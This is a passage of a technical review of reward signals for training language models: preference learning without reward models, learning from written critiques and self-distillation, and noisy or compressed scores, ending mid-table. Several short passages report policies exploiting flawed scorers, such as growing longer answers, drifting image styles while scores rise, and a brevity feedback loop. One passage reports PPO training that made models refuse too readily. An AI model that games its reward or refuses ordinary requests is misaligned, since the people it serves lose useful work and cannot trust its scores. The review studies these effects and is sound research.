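In the pen task, DPPO also scores 23 points higher than training with the true reward, which suggests that something other than the step rewards explains its advantage there. An and colleagues suggest that algorithms that estimate the value of actions work poorly with this hand's 24 dimensions of movement. The choice of algorithm also had a large effect in the kitchen, where replacing IQL with CQL, another standard algorithm, cut the score with the true reward from 54.7 to 11.8.

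Part of DPPO's lead comes from a training penalty unrelated to scalar rewards. An and colleagues noticed that predictors sometimes predicted a strong preference between two nearly identical segments, so they added a penalty that pulls the prediction towards 50 per cent when the segments largely overlap. Giving the baseline the same penalty raised its kitchen score from 44.1 to 49.4, within two points of DPPO. On the pen task, the baseline rose only to 51.8.

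They also fine-tuned a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. On 300 prompts, judges preferred the DPPO model over the original 69.7 per cent of the time, and a PPO model over the original 66.7 per cent of the time. The difference is nine prompts and could easily be chance. Both methods used the same preference predictor, and PPO used its output as an ordinary scalar reward, so the experiment compares two ways of training on a score and does not test whether to use one.

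### Rewards inside other functions

Hejna and Sadigh's own method, Inverse Preference Learning, removes the reward network by a substitution. Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a fixed policy, the reward for a step is whatever is left of this total after subtracting the expected value of the next state:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big(V(s')\big)$$

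Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. If $Q$ is 5, the next state is worth 4 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the step's reward must be 1.4. Since each function determines the other, only one has to be learned. Hejna and Sadigh put the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula, train $Q$ to fit the preferences, and improve the policy at the same time.

The method still assigns a reward to each step, and adding the same amount to every reward still leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. But this addition inflates $Q$, so the method needs a penalty that keeps rewards near zero. Without the penalty, performance on one Hopper dataset fell from 73.6 to 10.4.

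Inverse Preference Learning averaged 79.2 on the eight datasets with human labels. It matched Preference Transformer while using less than a tenth as many parameters, but scored below the re-tuned reward model, which averaged 83.7. Its results were also the most consistent across seeds, which Hejna and Sadigh attribute to having one fewer network whose errors can spread to the others. These are practical reasons to drop the reward model, whether or not it loses information.

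Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from the regret account and remove the value function as well. They add a bonus for randomness, with weight $\alpha$, to the goal of maximising reward. The optimal advantage of an action is then exactly $\alpha \log \pi^*(a|s)$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Replacing advantages with log-probabilities gives a preference model that contains nothing but the policy. Leaving out discounting, it is

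$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \sigma\Big(\alpha \sum_t \log \pi(a_t^+|s_t^+) - \alpha \sum_t \log \pi(a_t^-|s_t^-)\Big)$$

where the $\sigma$ in front of the bracket is the logistic function. Suppose the policy gives the two actions in a preferred segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in a rejected segment 0.5 and 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$ the segments' products are 0.2 and 0.05, so the model predicts the observed preference with probability 0.2/0.25, or 80 per cent. Training adjusts the policy to raise such predictions, much as DPO does for whole responses, and involves no reinforcement learning.

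This version does remove the ambiguity about constants. The probabilities of all actions in a state must sum to one, so training cannot raise all their logarithms by the same amount. Hejna and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret lead to the best policy. With limited data, many policies still fit the labels equally well. Some of them favour actions nobody recorded, and a practical version has to discourage those.

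On simulated robot-arm tasks using camera images as input, Contrastive Preference Learning matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times as fast with a quarter of the parameters. It beat them on five of six tasks when each segment appeared in more comparisons. Like Inverse Preference Learning, it achieved its gains with the same kind of feedback as earlier methods. A segment's score is still the sum of one number per step, and the label applies to that sum.

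### Asking about shorter segments

Asking annotators about fewer steps at a time is a more direct way to learn which steps mattered. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) does this without a reward model or a value function. It cuts trajectories from the current policy into segments and collects several votes on each pair of segments. It converts the first segment's share of the votes into a difference in score by inverting the logistic function. For example, 40 votes out of 50 gives $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. Training makes the actions in the first segment more likely in proportion to this difference, or less likely if it is negative, and uses clipping like PPO's to limit each change. All the actions in a segment still share one number, but a segment contains fewer actions than a full trajectory.

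Short segments have a cost. What happens in five steps of a robot's walk says little about whether it is about to fall, so annotators have to guess how the policy will continue. Assmus and colleagues build this guess into their model of preferences. Unlike the regret account, theirs does not require people to know what the best policy would do, only where the behaviour on the screen is heading. They then bound the error in the estimated value of a policy, with probability $1-\delta$, by

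$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L \log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

where $L$ is the length of a segment, $N$ is the total number of steps annotators watch per update, and $\nu$ is the largest possible error in their guesses. Longer segments mean fewer comparisons, which increases the first term. They also push the guess further into the future, where it counts for less, which reduces the second. At $\gamma = 0.99$, going from 5 steps to 50 multiplies the first term by 3.2 and cuts the second by 36 per cent. In experiments with HalfCheetah, the best length rose with the number of steps annotators could watch, as the bound predicts.

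Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with three methods that also have no reward model but compare whole trajectories, including an online version of DPO. On three simulated robots, with 100 seeds each, SP3O beat all three methods on the longest episodes for at least one segment length. They also trained a 6-billion-parameter language model to write less toxic text, using single sentences as segments and a toxicity classifier in place of annotators. For a given drift from the original model, SP3O reduced toxicity more than online DPO and about as much as P3O, the third method in that test. With longer texts, SP3O learned in fewer steps, while the other two slowed down.

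All these preferences were simulated. In the robot tasks, the script judged each segment using the reward the policy actually went on to collect, which a human judge would have had to guess. Assmus and colleagues also did not include a two-stage pipeline, so their results favour short segments over long ones but do not show whether a reward model would have done worse with the same preferences.

Reward models are attractive because learning without one takes many votes. The settings of the robot experiments, with episodes of 1,000 steps and segments of 50, imply 900 pairs per update and 50 votes per pair, or 4.5 million votes over 100 updates. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain. They suggest asking an AI system for the votes or training a preference model to replace the annotators, and note that the preference model may bring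 back some of the problems of a reward model.

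## Written feedback reduced to a number

A score for a whole response rates only its overall quality. Comparing shorter segments can show roughly where a trajectory went wrong. A written critique can do this too, and can describe the mistake and how to fix it.

Suppose a language model has to write a function that returns the average of the even numbers in a list, or 0 if the list has none. Its first program divides the sum of the even numbers by their count without checking that the count isn't zero. On the list [1, 3] it crashes, and the error message gives the line and the cause, division by zero. Its second program has the check but averages the odd numbers instead of the even ones. On the list [2, 4] it returns 0, and the test report gives the expected answer, 3. Both programs fail their tests, so both score 0.

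If a third program passes, GRPO gives the three programs advantages of −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41. The update pushes down the probability of every token in both failed programs with the same weight, including those in correct lines. If the third program fails too, all the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change.

The error message allows a more specific update. We can put it in the prompt and recompute the same model's probability for each token of its first program. At the start of the faulty line, the model might originally have given "return" a probability of 0.9 and "if" a probability of 0.1. With the message in the prompt, these might become 0.2 and 0.8. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probabilities, −1.5 and 2.1, can serve as advantages for the two tokens. The probabilities of tokens in the correct lines hardly change, so their advantages are close to zero. For the second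 program, the same procedure would mainly affect the test that selects odd numbers.

Scores could eventually teach the policy both lessons, but only after many attempts, some of which have to succeed.

### Bits per attempt

A pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit of information per attempt. If the policy passes with probability $p$, the average in bits is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

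A pass/fail reward carries at most 1 bit of information when the probability of success, $p$, is 0.5, and at most 0.08 bits when $p = 0.01$. At $p = 0.01$, 92 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain no success, so they provide no learning signal for GRPO. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a simplified model of early training, estimating even one component of the policy gradient can take on the order of $1/p$ attempts. A choice between two responses also gives at most 1 bit, and a score on a ten-point scale gives at most 3.3 bits.

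A critique of a few sentences can contain hundreds of bits, but many of them concern only its wording. If a failed program has one of eight equally likely faults, a message that identifies the fault gives 3 bits about it. Adding a random 64-bit error code adds 64 bits to the message but none about the fault. Feedback can improve the policy only through information about what the annotators want, which is the quantity in the data-processing inequality, and only if the policy can learn something from it that carries over to other prompts.

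### Learning from a revised answer

Song and colleagues use critiques during training to improve the answers a model gives later, when no critique is available. Their self-distillation method has four steps:

1. The policy answers a prompt, and the answer gets a score.
2. A judge writes a critique of the answer.
3. The policy answers again with its first answer and the critique in the prompt, and the second answer gets a score.
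4. Training changes the probability of the second answer as a response to the original prompt, without the critique.

The advantage in the last step is the second answer's score minus the average score of the first answers. Suppose two of eight first answers are correct and the critiques lead to eight correct second answers. Each second answer then has an advantage of 0.75. Subtracting the average of the second answers instead would give each an advantage of zero, even though the critiques had worked as well as they could.

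The policy wrote the second answers with a critique in its prompt, so they are not a fair sample of what it would write without one. The standard correction multiplies each update by the answer's probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. If each of 100 tokens is 10 per cent less likely without the critique, that ratio is about 1 in 38,000, and a few unusual answers can dominate training. Song and colleagues got better results by omitting the correction and accepting some bias.

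Their other method, feedback modelling, uses ordinary reinforcement learning but also trains the policy to predict the judge's critique of each answer. Every token of the critique then provides a training signal, even when all the policy's answers fail. After training, the model can also critique and revise its own answers, although the improvement levels off after a few rounds.

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the judge was a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of first answers that were correct when the prompt contained no critique.

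| Task | Before training | GRPO, one answer | GRPO, two answers with a critique | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

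The mathematics rows show models trained on the DAPO problem set. The gains there are much smaller than on the puzzles, and the difference between 5.8 and 8.8 per cent on AIME is about one problem in thirty. On LitBench, a story-writing task, an AI judge's average score was 6.8 out of 10 with one-answer GRPO, 8.8 with self-distillation and 8.4 with feedback modelling.

GRPO with two answers controls for the extra attempt and for having critiques in the training conversations. On two of the puzzles it did no better than GRPO with one answer, so the policy had learned to use critiques but not to solve the puzzles without them. But on Binary Matrix, it accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

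Song and colleagues also replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse on Knights and Knaves and MATH500. This is good evidence that the content of the critiques mattered, because a second attempt can be useful even without a critique. *A Brief Overview* (2026) describes one such method, SD-Zero, in which the model revises its answer given only that answer and a binary reward.

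The judge's strength is harder to rule out as an explanation. The judge has almost thirty times as many parameters as the policy and can solve problems that the policy can't, so its critiques may pass on parts of the solution. The gain over GRPO therefore combines the benefit of written feedback with help from a stronger model. Training on the judge's own solutions, or on critiques written by a model as weak as the policy, would help separate these effects, but the main comparison includes neither.

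### Re-evaluating an answer after an error message

The calculation with the division error follows Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) proposes this method for tasks whose environment returns text. The same model serves as student and teacher. The student answers the question. The teacher's prompt contains the question, the error output and, if another attempt in the group succeeded, that attempt. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at every position in the student's original answer.

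SDPO's only extra computation is recomputing the probabilities of an existing answer, which is much faster than generating a second one. It doesn't need a stronger critic. Training can become unstable because the teacher changes along with the student, so the teacher uses a slowly moving average of the student's weights or stays close to the initial model.

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6. SDPO reached 48.8 per cent accuracy and GRPO 41.2, and SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. In ablations, SDPO reached 39.9 per cent after 60 steps with only the error output in the teacher's prompt, 42.6 with only a successful attempt, and 48.3 with both. GRPO also has the successful attempts, which it rewards with a 1, so including them in the prompt adds no new information from outside. The 5.7-point gain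 from adding error output to a successful attempt is therefore a better estimate of what the error output contributed than the 7.6-point gap between SDPO and GRPO.

Hübotter and colleagues also tested another version of SDPO, which averages the advantages over all the tokens of an answer, leaving one number per answer, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but better than GRPO. A single number can therefore preserve some of the benefit of written feedback if the text helps determine that number.

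SDPO also beat GRPO on science questions and tool use, averaging 70.2 per cent to GRPO's 66.6, although these tasks returned only scores. The teacher's prompt for these tasks contained successful attempts but no error messages. Both methods had the same feedback, so the gain must come from how SDPO uses its data.

### The gains on new problems

Hübotter and colleagues trained on all 131 programming problems using half of each problem's tests, then evaluated on the same problems using all the tests. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with separate problems for training and evaluation. They ran each method for 200 steps with four random seeds. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

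| Model | SDPO, training problems with new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO had learned programs that solved the training problems, but it had not become better at programming. Memorising solutions is easy with so few problems, but GRPO trained on the same ones and still improved on new problems. It also produced more varied solutions. Even on the training problems, SDPO's lead on the two Qwen models disappeared after about 160 steps, and the original comparison had stopped at around 80.

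The science and tool-use results also weakened. Adhinarta and colleagues found almost equal accuracy in each model's training domain, 66.1 per cent for SDPO and 67.0 per cent for GRPO. Training on one of the four sciences with SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other domains by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it by about 1 point.

To look for a cause, they compared each method's first update with the direction that would raise the reward on new problems. On Qwen3-8B the cosine similarity was 0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO. SDPO's updates were far more consistent across seeds, so it did provide the less noisy signal it was meant to provide, but that signal didn't point towards better performance on new problems.

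This criticism does not apply to another experiment by Hübotter and colleagues, where the aim was to solve individual problems. They applied SDPO separately to nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solves, updating the model after each batch of failed attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for repeated sampling and 36 per cent for a conversation in which the model received the same kind of feedback but its weights did not change. Error messages have a clear advantage here because a pass-or-fail reward gives no signal before the first success. However, SDPO uses extra computation for training, and nine problems is a small sample.

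### When a more informative prompt makes training worse

A teacher with more information about the right answer can be worse to imitate. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 difficult mathematics problems. Without help, it solved 30 per cent and used about 13,000 tokens per response, including 183 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With a full solution in the prompt, it solved 98 per cent and used about 1,900 tokens per response, including 9 such words.

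Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses of each kind. Responses written without help lowered its AIME 2024 accuracy from 54.8 to 51.0 per cent, while those written with the solution lowered it to 20.2 per cent. The model had learned to answer briefly and confidently, as if it still had the solution. SDPO with full solutions reduced AIME accuracy by about 40 per cent for the same reason, and giving the teacher a less complete solution made the drop smaller. Error messages and short critiques usually reveal less than a full solution, so they may do less harm, but these experiments did not test them.

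Sometimes training barely uses the extra text. Adhinarta and colleagues examined a related method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), whose teacher has a reference solution in its prompt, and replaced each solution with one for a different problem. Qwen3-8B students averaged 33.2 per cent accuracy on three mathematics competitions when the teacher had the wrong solutions, 33.1 when it had the right ones and 44.6 when it had none. These students answered without a separate reasoning stage, but their teacher had used one, and they had learned from it to reason at length. Pairing each answer with a critique intended for another answer would be a similarly easy test of methods that learn from critiques.

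Yang, Meng and Wen (2026), in *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Although the teacher, which had a successful attempt in its prompt, did better than the student, the student stopped improving and fell back on stock patterns of reasoning and searching that had little to do with the question. A slowly changing teacher eventually helped, but adding successful attempts to the prompt of a stronger, separate teacher gave worse results than using that teacher without them.

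### Conditioning a policy on feedback

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, give the example of two critiques that might both become a score of 0.8. One calls a response redundant but correct, and the other calls it compact but full of typos. Their method keeps the critiques by putting them in the policy's prompt.

In the offline stage, the policy learns to produce each recorded response given the instruction and the critique the response received, including the bad responses. In use, the prompt contains the critique that the user would like to be true, such as "Accurate and clear". If training succeeds completely, the resulting feedback-conditional policy (FCP) is

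$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(c \mid x, y)$$

Suppose the reference policy answers correctly 10 per cent of the time, and the judge describes 80 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong answers as "accurate and clear". Asking for an accurate and clear answer then raises the share of correct answers to $0.08/(0.08 + 0.09)$, or 47 per cent.

In the online stage, the policy is prompted to write responses that merit praise, a judge writes new critiques of them, and the policy trains on each response paired with the critique it actually received. A bad response therefore becomes an example of what earns criticism, even though the prompt requested a good one.

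Luo and colleagues show that for any critique $c$, this policy also maximises an ordinary scalar reward, $\log P(c \mid x, y)$, with a drift penalty of weight one. So one number per response is enough for a single critique. The text is useful because it lets the same policy respond to many critiques, each with its own reward.

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B and used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to supply both the critiques for FCP and the scores for GRPO, so neither method had the advantage of a stronger critic. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

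| Training | Five mathematics benchmarks | Three general reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| FCP, offline stage only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| FCP, both stages | 38.7 | 47.8 |

FCP roughly matches the best score-based method in each column. Keeping the whole critique made little difference to accuracy on tasks where correctness is the main goal, but it did make the policy easier to steer. On MATH500, FCP's accuracy after the offline stage was 68.5 per cent when prompted for a good solution and 17.1 per cent when prompted for an incoherent one. A critique that mentioned unnecessary code raised the share of responses with code from 23 to 74 per cent. An ordinary instruction-tuned model given the same critiques hardly changed its behaviour.

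The method still uses some scores and correctness labels. Luo and colleagues dropped prompts whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, chose one right and one wrong answer for each remaining prompt, and used GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which critiques counted as positive. They also had to remove critiques that praised brevity, because short responses earned such praise and training on them made later responses shorter, creating a feedback loop.

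### A reward model that outputs text

In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025) keep the two-stage pipeline but train the reward model to generate text. The model learns to output the preferred response when given the rejected one, and to repeat a response that is already preferred. The text is therefore a corrected answer rather than a critique.

Policy training still needs numerical rewards, so the method derives them by comparing the policy's response with the reward model's output. For example, the policy might write "The sky is blue because it reflects the sea" where the reward model would write "The sky is blue because air scatters blue light". If each word is a token, the first five words match and get +1 each. From the first mismatch on, a word gets −1 if the reward model would have chosen a different word at that point, and 0 if it would have chosen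 the same one. The word "it" therefore gets −1. If the reward model would also have replaced "reflects" and "sea" but kept "the", the remaining words get −1, 0 and −1.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B with three datasets: safety dialogues, dialogue summaries and summaries of Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as judge, PPO with these token rewards beat PPO with an ordinary reward model in 76.9 per cent of comparisons on average. When they gave the policy only the sum of the token rewards, it still won 73.5 per cent on average. Most of the improvement by this measure therefore remained when each response received a single number.

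The safety task shows a larger benefit from separate token rewards. Ordinary PPO made the models refuse too readily, and Gemma-2B's usefulness score fell from −3.5 to −9.6. The score was −9.2 with the summed reward and −4.1 with token rewards. A reward for particular words can discourage unsafe text without making a blanket refusal the easiest way to score well.

Both reward models learned from the same preference pairs, so the new one had no extra annotator judgements. It learned to reproduce the preferred response word by word, whereas an ordinary reward model only learns to score that response higher. The experiment is therefore evidence that existing comparisons can be used better, which could also improve a scalar reward.

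### Who supplies the feedback

None of these four methods learned from human-written critiques. Song et al. and Luo et al. used AI judges, while SDPO used program errors and the model's own successes. Zhou et al. used human preferences for the safety dialogues and Reddit summaries, but GPT-4's preferences for the dialogue summaries. The evidence for using people's written reasons therefore comes largely from machine-written substitutes.

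Program errors cost almost nothing to collect, but careful human critiques are expensive, and the comments users leave anyway are often vague. Luo and colleagues had GPT-5-nano imitate a professional reviewer and a casual user. Average mathematics accuracy was 35.3 per cent with the reviewer's critiques and 32.8 per cent with the user's. Casual comments were therefore still useful, although real users may be less reliable than an AI model imitating them.

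A wrong critique can do more specific damage than a wrong score. If a judge mistakenly recommends removing the check for an empty list, SDPO would train the policy to remove it. Song and colleagues' self-distillation has some protection because it scores the revised answer separately. A revision that fails its tests gets a zero or negative advantage, so training does not reinforce it. This protection depends on a reliable score. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that misleading feedback may prevent SDPO from learning.

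The policy also has to be able to interpret the feedback. SDPO did worse than GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), SDPO's mathematics score fell to zero within 20 steps when training started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which has no instruction training. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiments, mixing in GRPO's advantages helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the larger ones. More recent work often keeps both written feedback and scalar rewards. *More Than a Score* (2026) describes methods that combine critiques with scalar rewards during online training and use successful revisions to guide the policy.

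## Scores too noisy to rank good answers

A language model might judge travel plans by scoring each one from 0 to 1. Early in training, some plans are sensible and others would make the traveler miss the last train, so the scores vary widely. Later, every plan is decent and the scores all fall between 0.8 and 0.9. The plans still differ in quality, but their scores differ no more than the judge's repeated scores for a single plan.

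A precise enough scalar score could rank any set of plans that has a consistent order, even if two plans scored as close as 0.853 and 0.857. Training loses resolution here because the judge estimates each score imprecisely, not because the score is a scalar.

Take four plans whose true qualities have a standard deviation of 0.022, and a judge whose errors are about as large. One round of scoring might give:

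| Plan | True quality | Judge's score | GRPO advantage from true quality | GRPO advantage from score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.34 | 0 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.82 | −0.45 | −1.18 |
| D | 0.82 | 0.84 | −1.34 | −0.39 |

Training on these scores does not reinforce the best plan, and it pushes C down three times as hard as D, even though D is the worse plan. The same errors would have done little harm early in training. If the true qualities had been 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the advantages would have been 1.26, 0.61, −0.56 and −1.31, close to the correct ones.

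### Dividing by a small spread

If the judge's errors are independent of quality, noise makes up this share of the variance in the scores:

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2}$$

Here $f$ is the true quality and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the errors. With errors of 0.022, the share is 1 per cent in the early group and 50 per cent in the late one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives both groups advantages of the same overall size, so the late group moves the policy about as far as the early one. Without the division, the late group's advantages would be 0, 0.04, −0.03 and −0.01, so the update would be small, though the order would still be wrong.

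*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyses this case and tests removing the division. Doing so improved both the quality and the variety of the answers when a Bradley–Terry reward model supplied the scores, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a single prompt and a given amount of noise, halving the variance of the rewards doubles a lower bound on the squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate.

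Pass-or-fail rewards limit the effect of dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of eight answers with at least one pass and one failure, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division changes the relative size of updates by a factor of 1.51 at most. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) contrasts this with rewards averaged over 40 people's answers, where the division can magnify one person's vote 40 times. One run with such rewards diverged. Another, which used a different model and controlled for length, did about as well as training on pass-or-fail rewards, so the fortyfold figure is a worst case.

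He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained models on mathematics with pass-or-fail rewards and found that 28 to 45 per cent of groups of answers had identical rewards and so gave no learning signal. A noisy judge rarely gives identical scores, so a group of equally good answers produces a full-sized update in a random direction, which is worse than no update.

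Random errors partly cancel over thousands of groups, so they mainly waste samples, but a consistent bias does not cancel. If a judge scores longer answers slightly higher, the longest answer in every group of otherwise equal answers gets a large advantage, and the policy learns to write longer answers.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Removing the noise would not be enough, because a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly while giving almost the same score to all the responses the current policy is likely to produce. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of pairs it ranks correctly, so it can miss this problem. Razin and colleagues study reward variance, which is how much the scores vary across the policy's likely responses.

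Razin and colleagues' main theorem gives a lower bound on the time training takes to raise the expected reward by a given amount, whether measured by the reward model's score or by the true reward. The bound grows with the inverse cube root of the reward variance under the initial policy, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. Low variance slows training because, when likely responses have nearly equal scores, small changes to the policy barely alter the expected score and the gradient is close to zero. They also prove that the higher derivatives are small, which prevents the gradient from growing quickly. The theorem assumes exact gradients, so sampling noise does not cause the slowness.

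They also prove that, for any initial policy small enough to store as a table, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly, while some almost completely inaccurate one makes it rise fast. The inaccurate model can do this by scoring one good response far above everything else. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because a model may give clearly different scores to the responses that one policy tends to produce but not to those of another.

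The experiments used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement to define the true reward. Razin and colleagues fitted five reward models to ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy itself. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They then put all the models' scores on a common scale and used them to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with RLOO. This method is related to GRPO but does not divide by the standard deviation.

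| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Fitted, no pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM (the true reward) | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a fitted reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. Across the reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one epoch. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with that gain, which is negative partly because of the deliberately squeezed model. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

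Accuracy matters more as training goes on. With the fitted models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, one model had the highest variance for every starting policy. Training with it raised the scores it gave more than training with any other model raised that model's scores, but it was too inaccurate to produce the best policy.

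Razin and colleagues point out that multiplying all the scores by a constant also multiplies the noise in the estimated gradient, and doing so did not change the pattern in preliminary tests. GRPO's division rescales scores in the same way, but with a different constant for each group. Developers can therefore leave compressed scores as they are and train slowly, or magnify them and train partly on noise. To do better, they need more samples per prompt or a scorer that separates good answers more clearly.

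### Comparing answers within a group

A judge may separate two plans better when it sees them together than when it scores each alone. Part of the error in a score may come from how strict the judge happens to be on that occasion, and this part cancels in a joint comparison if it affects both plans equally. Suppose strictness varies with a standard deviation of 0.020 and the remaining errors with one of 0.010, which together give a single score the error of 0.022 from the earlier example. If two plans differ by 0.02, separate scoring puts them in the wrong order 26 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for joint comparison.

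*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that plan trips and write research reports. It describes scores compressed into a range such as 0.8 to 0.9. When a judge repeatedly scored one example group of trajectories, the noise in each trajectory's score was comparable to the spread between trajectories. One group is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but it shows that the problem occurred in a real training run.

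Their judge, the language model Qwen3-Max, receives two trajectories at once, including their reasoning, tool calls and final answers, and scores both against a rubric. It then scores them again in the reverse order, and the trajectory with the higher total wins.

Comparing every pair in a group of $N$ takes $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons, or 120 for a group of 16. ArenaRL uses a seeded knockout tournament instead:

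1. The policy produces one trajectory by always choosing the likeliest next token. This trajectory serves as an anchor.
2. The judge compares each of the other trajectories with the anchor, which takes $N-1$ comparisons and gives a provisional order.
3. The trajectories enter a knockout, with the top seed against the bottom seed and so on, so that good ones do not eliminate each other early. This takes another $N-1$ comparisons.
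4. The round a trajectory reaches determines its rank, and average scores break ties.

The seeded knockout takes $2N-2$ comparisons for a group of $N$, or 30 for a group of 16. With groups of eight, a policy trained on full comparison won 32.9 per cent of the time on a travel-planning benchmark, and one trained on the seeded knockout won 32.5 per cent with half as many comparisons. A double-elimination tournament with random seeding used as many comparisons as the seeded knockout, and its policy won 30.2 per cent. Comparing each trajectory only with the anchor gave a win rate of 27.8 per cent.

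ArenaRL then converts the ranks into evenly spaced rewards from 1 down to 0 and standardises them as GRPO does. For four plans, the advantages are always 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The policy therefore still trains on one number per trajectory. Like most methods of this kind, ArenaRL changes how developers obtain that number.

Zhang and colleagues compared ArenaRL with GRPO, starting both from Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on example trajectories. The win rates are against trajectories from strong proprietary models.

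| Method | Travel planning, win rate | Research reports, win rate | Research reports completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% |
| GRPO with scores | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% |

On three writing benchmarks, the average score was 72.2 for the starting model, 73.6 for GRPO and 80.3 for ArenaRL.

These gains are large, but the methods also differed in what the judge saw: GRPO's judge scored only the final answer, while ArenaRL's also had the reasoning and the tool calls. The results also do not suggest that the policy's answers had all become good. GRPO's travel plans never improved on the starting model's, so if compressed scores were the obstacle, they were compressed among mediocre plans. In the research task, much of ArenaRL's benefit came from completing its reports, not from subtle improvements in their quality. The research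 win rates count only completed reports, so GRPO's 25.2 per cent is based on 17 reports.

### The same scores as win rates

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, ran an experiment that held the scorer fixed. They trained FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, with groups of eight images per prompt. When the reward came from a model called UnifiedReward, the score kept rising while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. With another scorer, HPSv2, the images became over-saturated and their quality collapsed at around step 160. Wang and colleagues blame dividing by the small spread of scores within a group, which turns trivial differences in score into large advantages.

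Pref-GRPO uses a separate model, UnifiedReward-Think, to compare the images in pairs. Each image's reward is its win rate, the share of the other seven images that it beats. As a control, Wang and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's original scores into win rates, counting an image as beating every image with a lower score. The table gives results on two benchmarks that measure how well images match their prompts.

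| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
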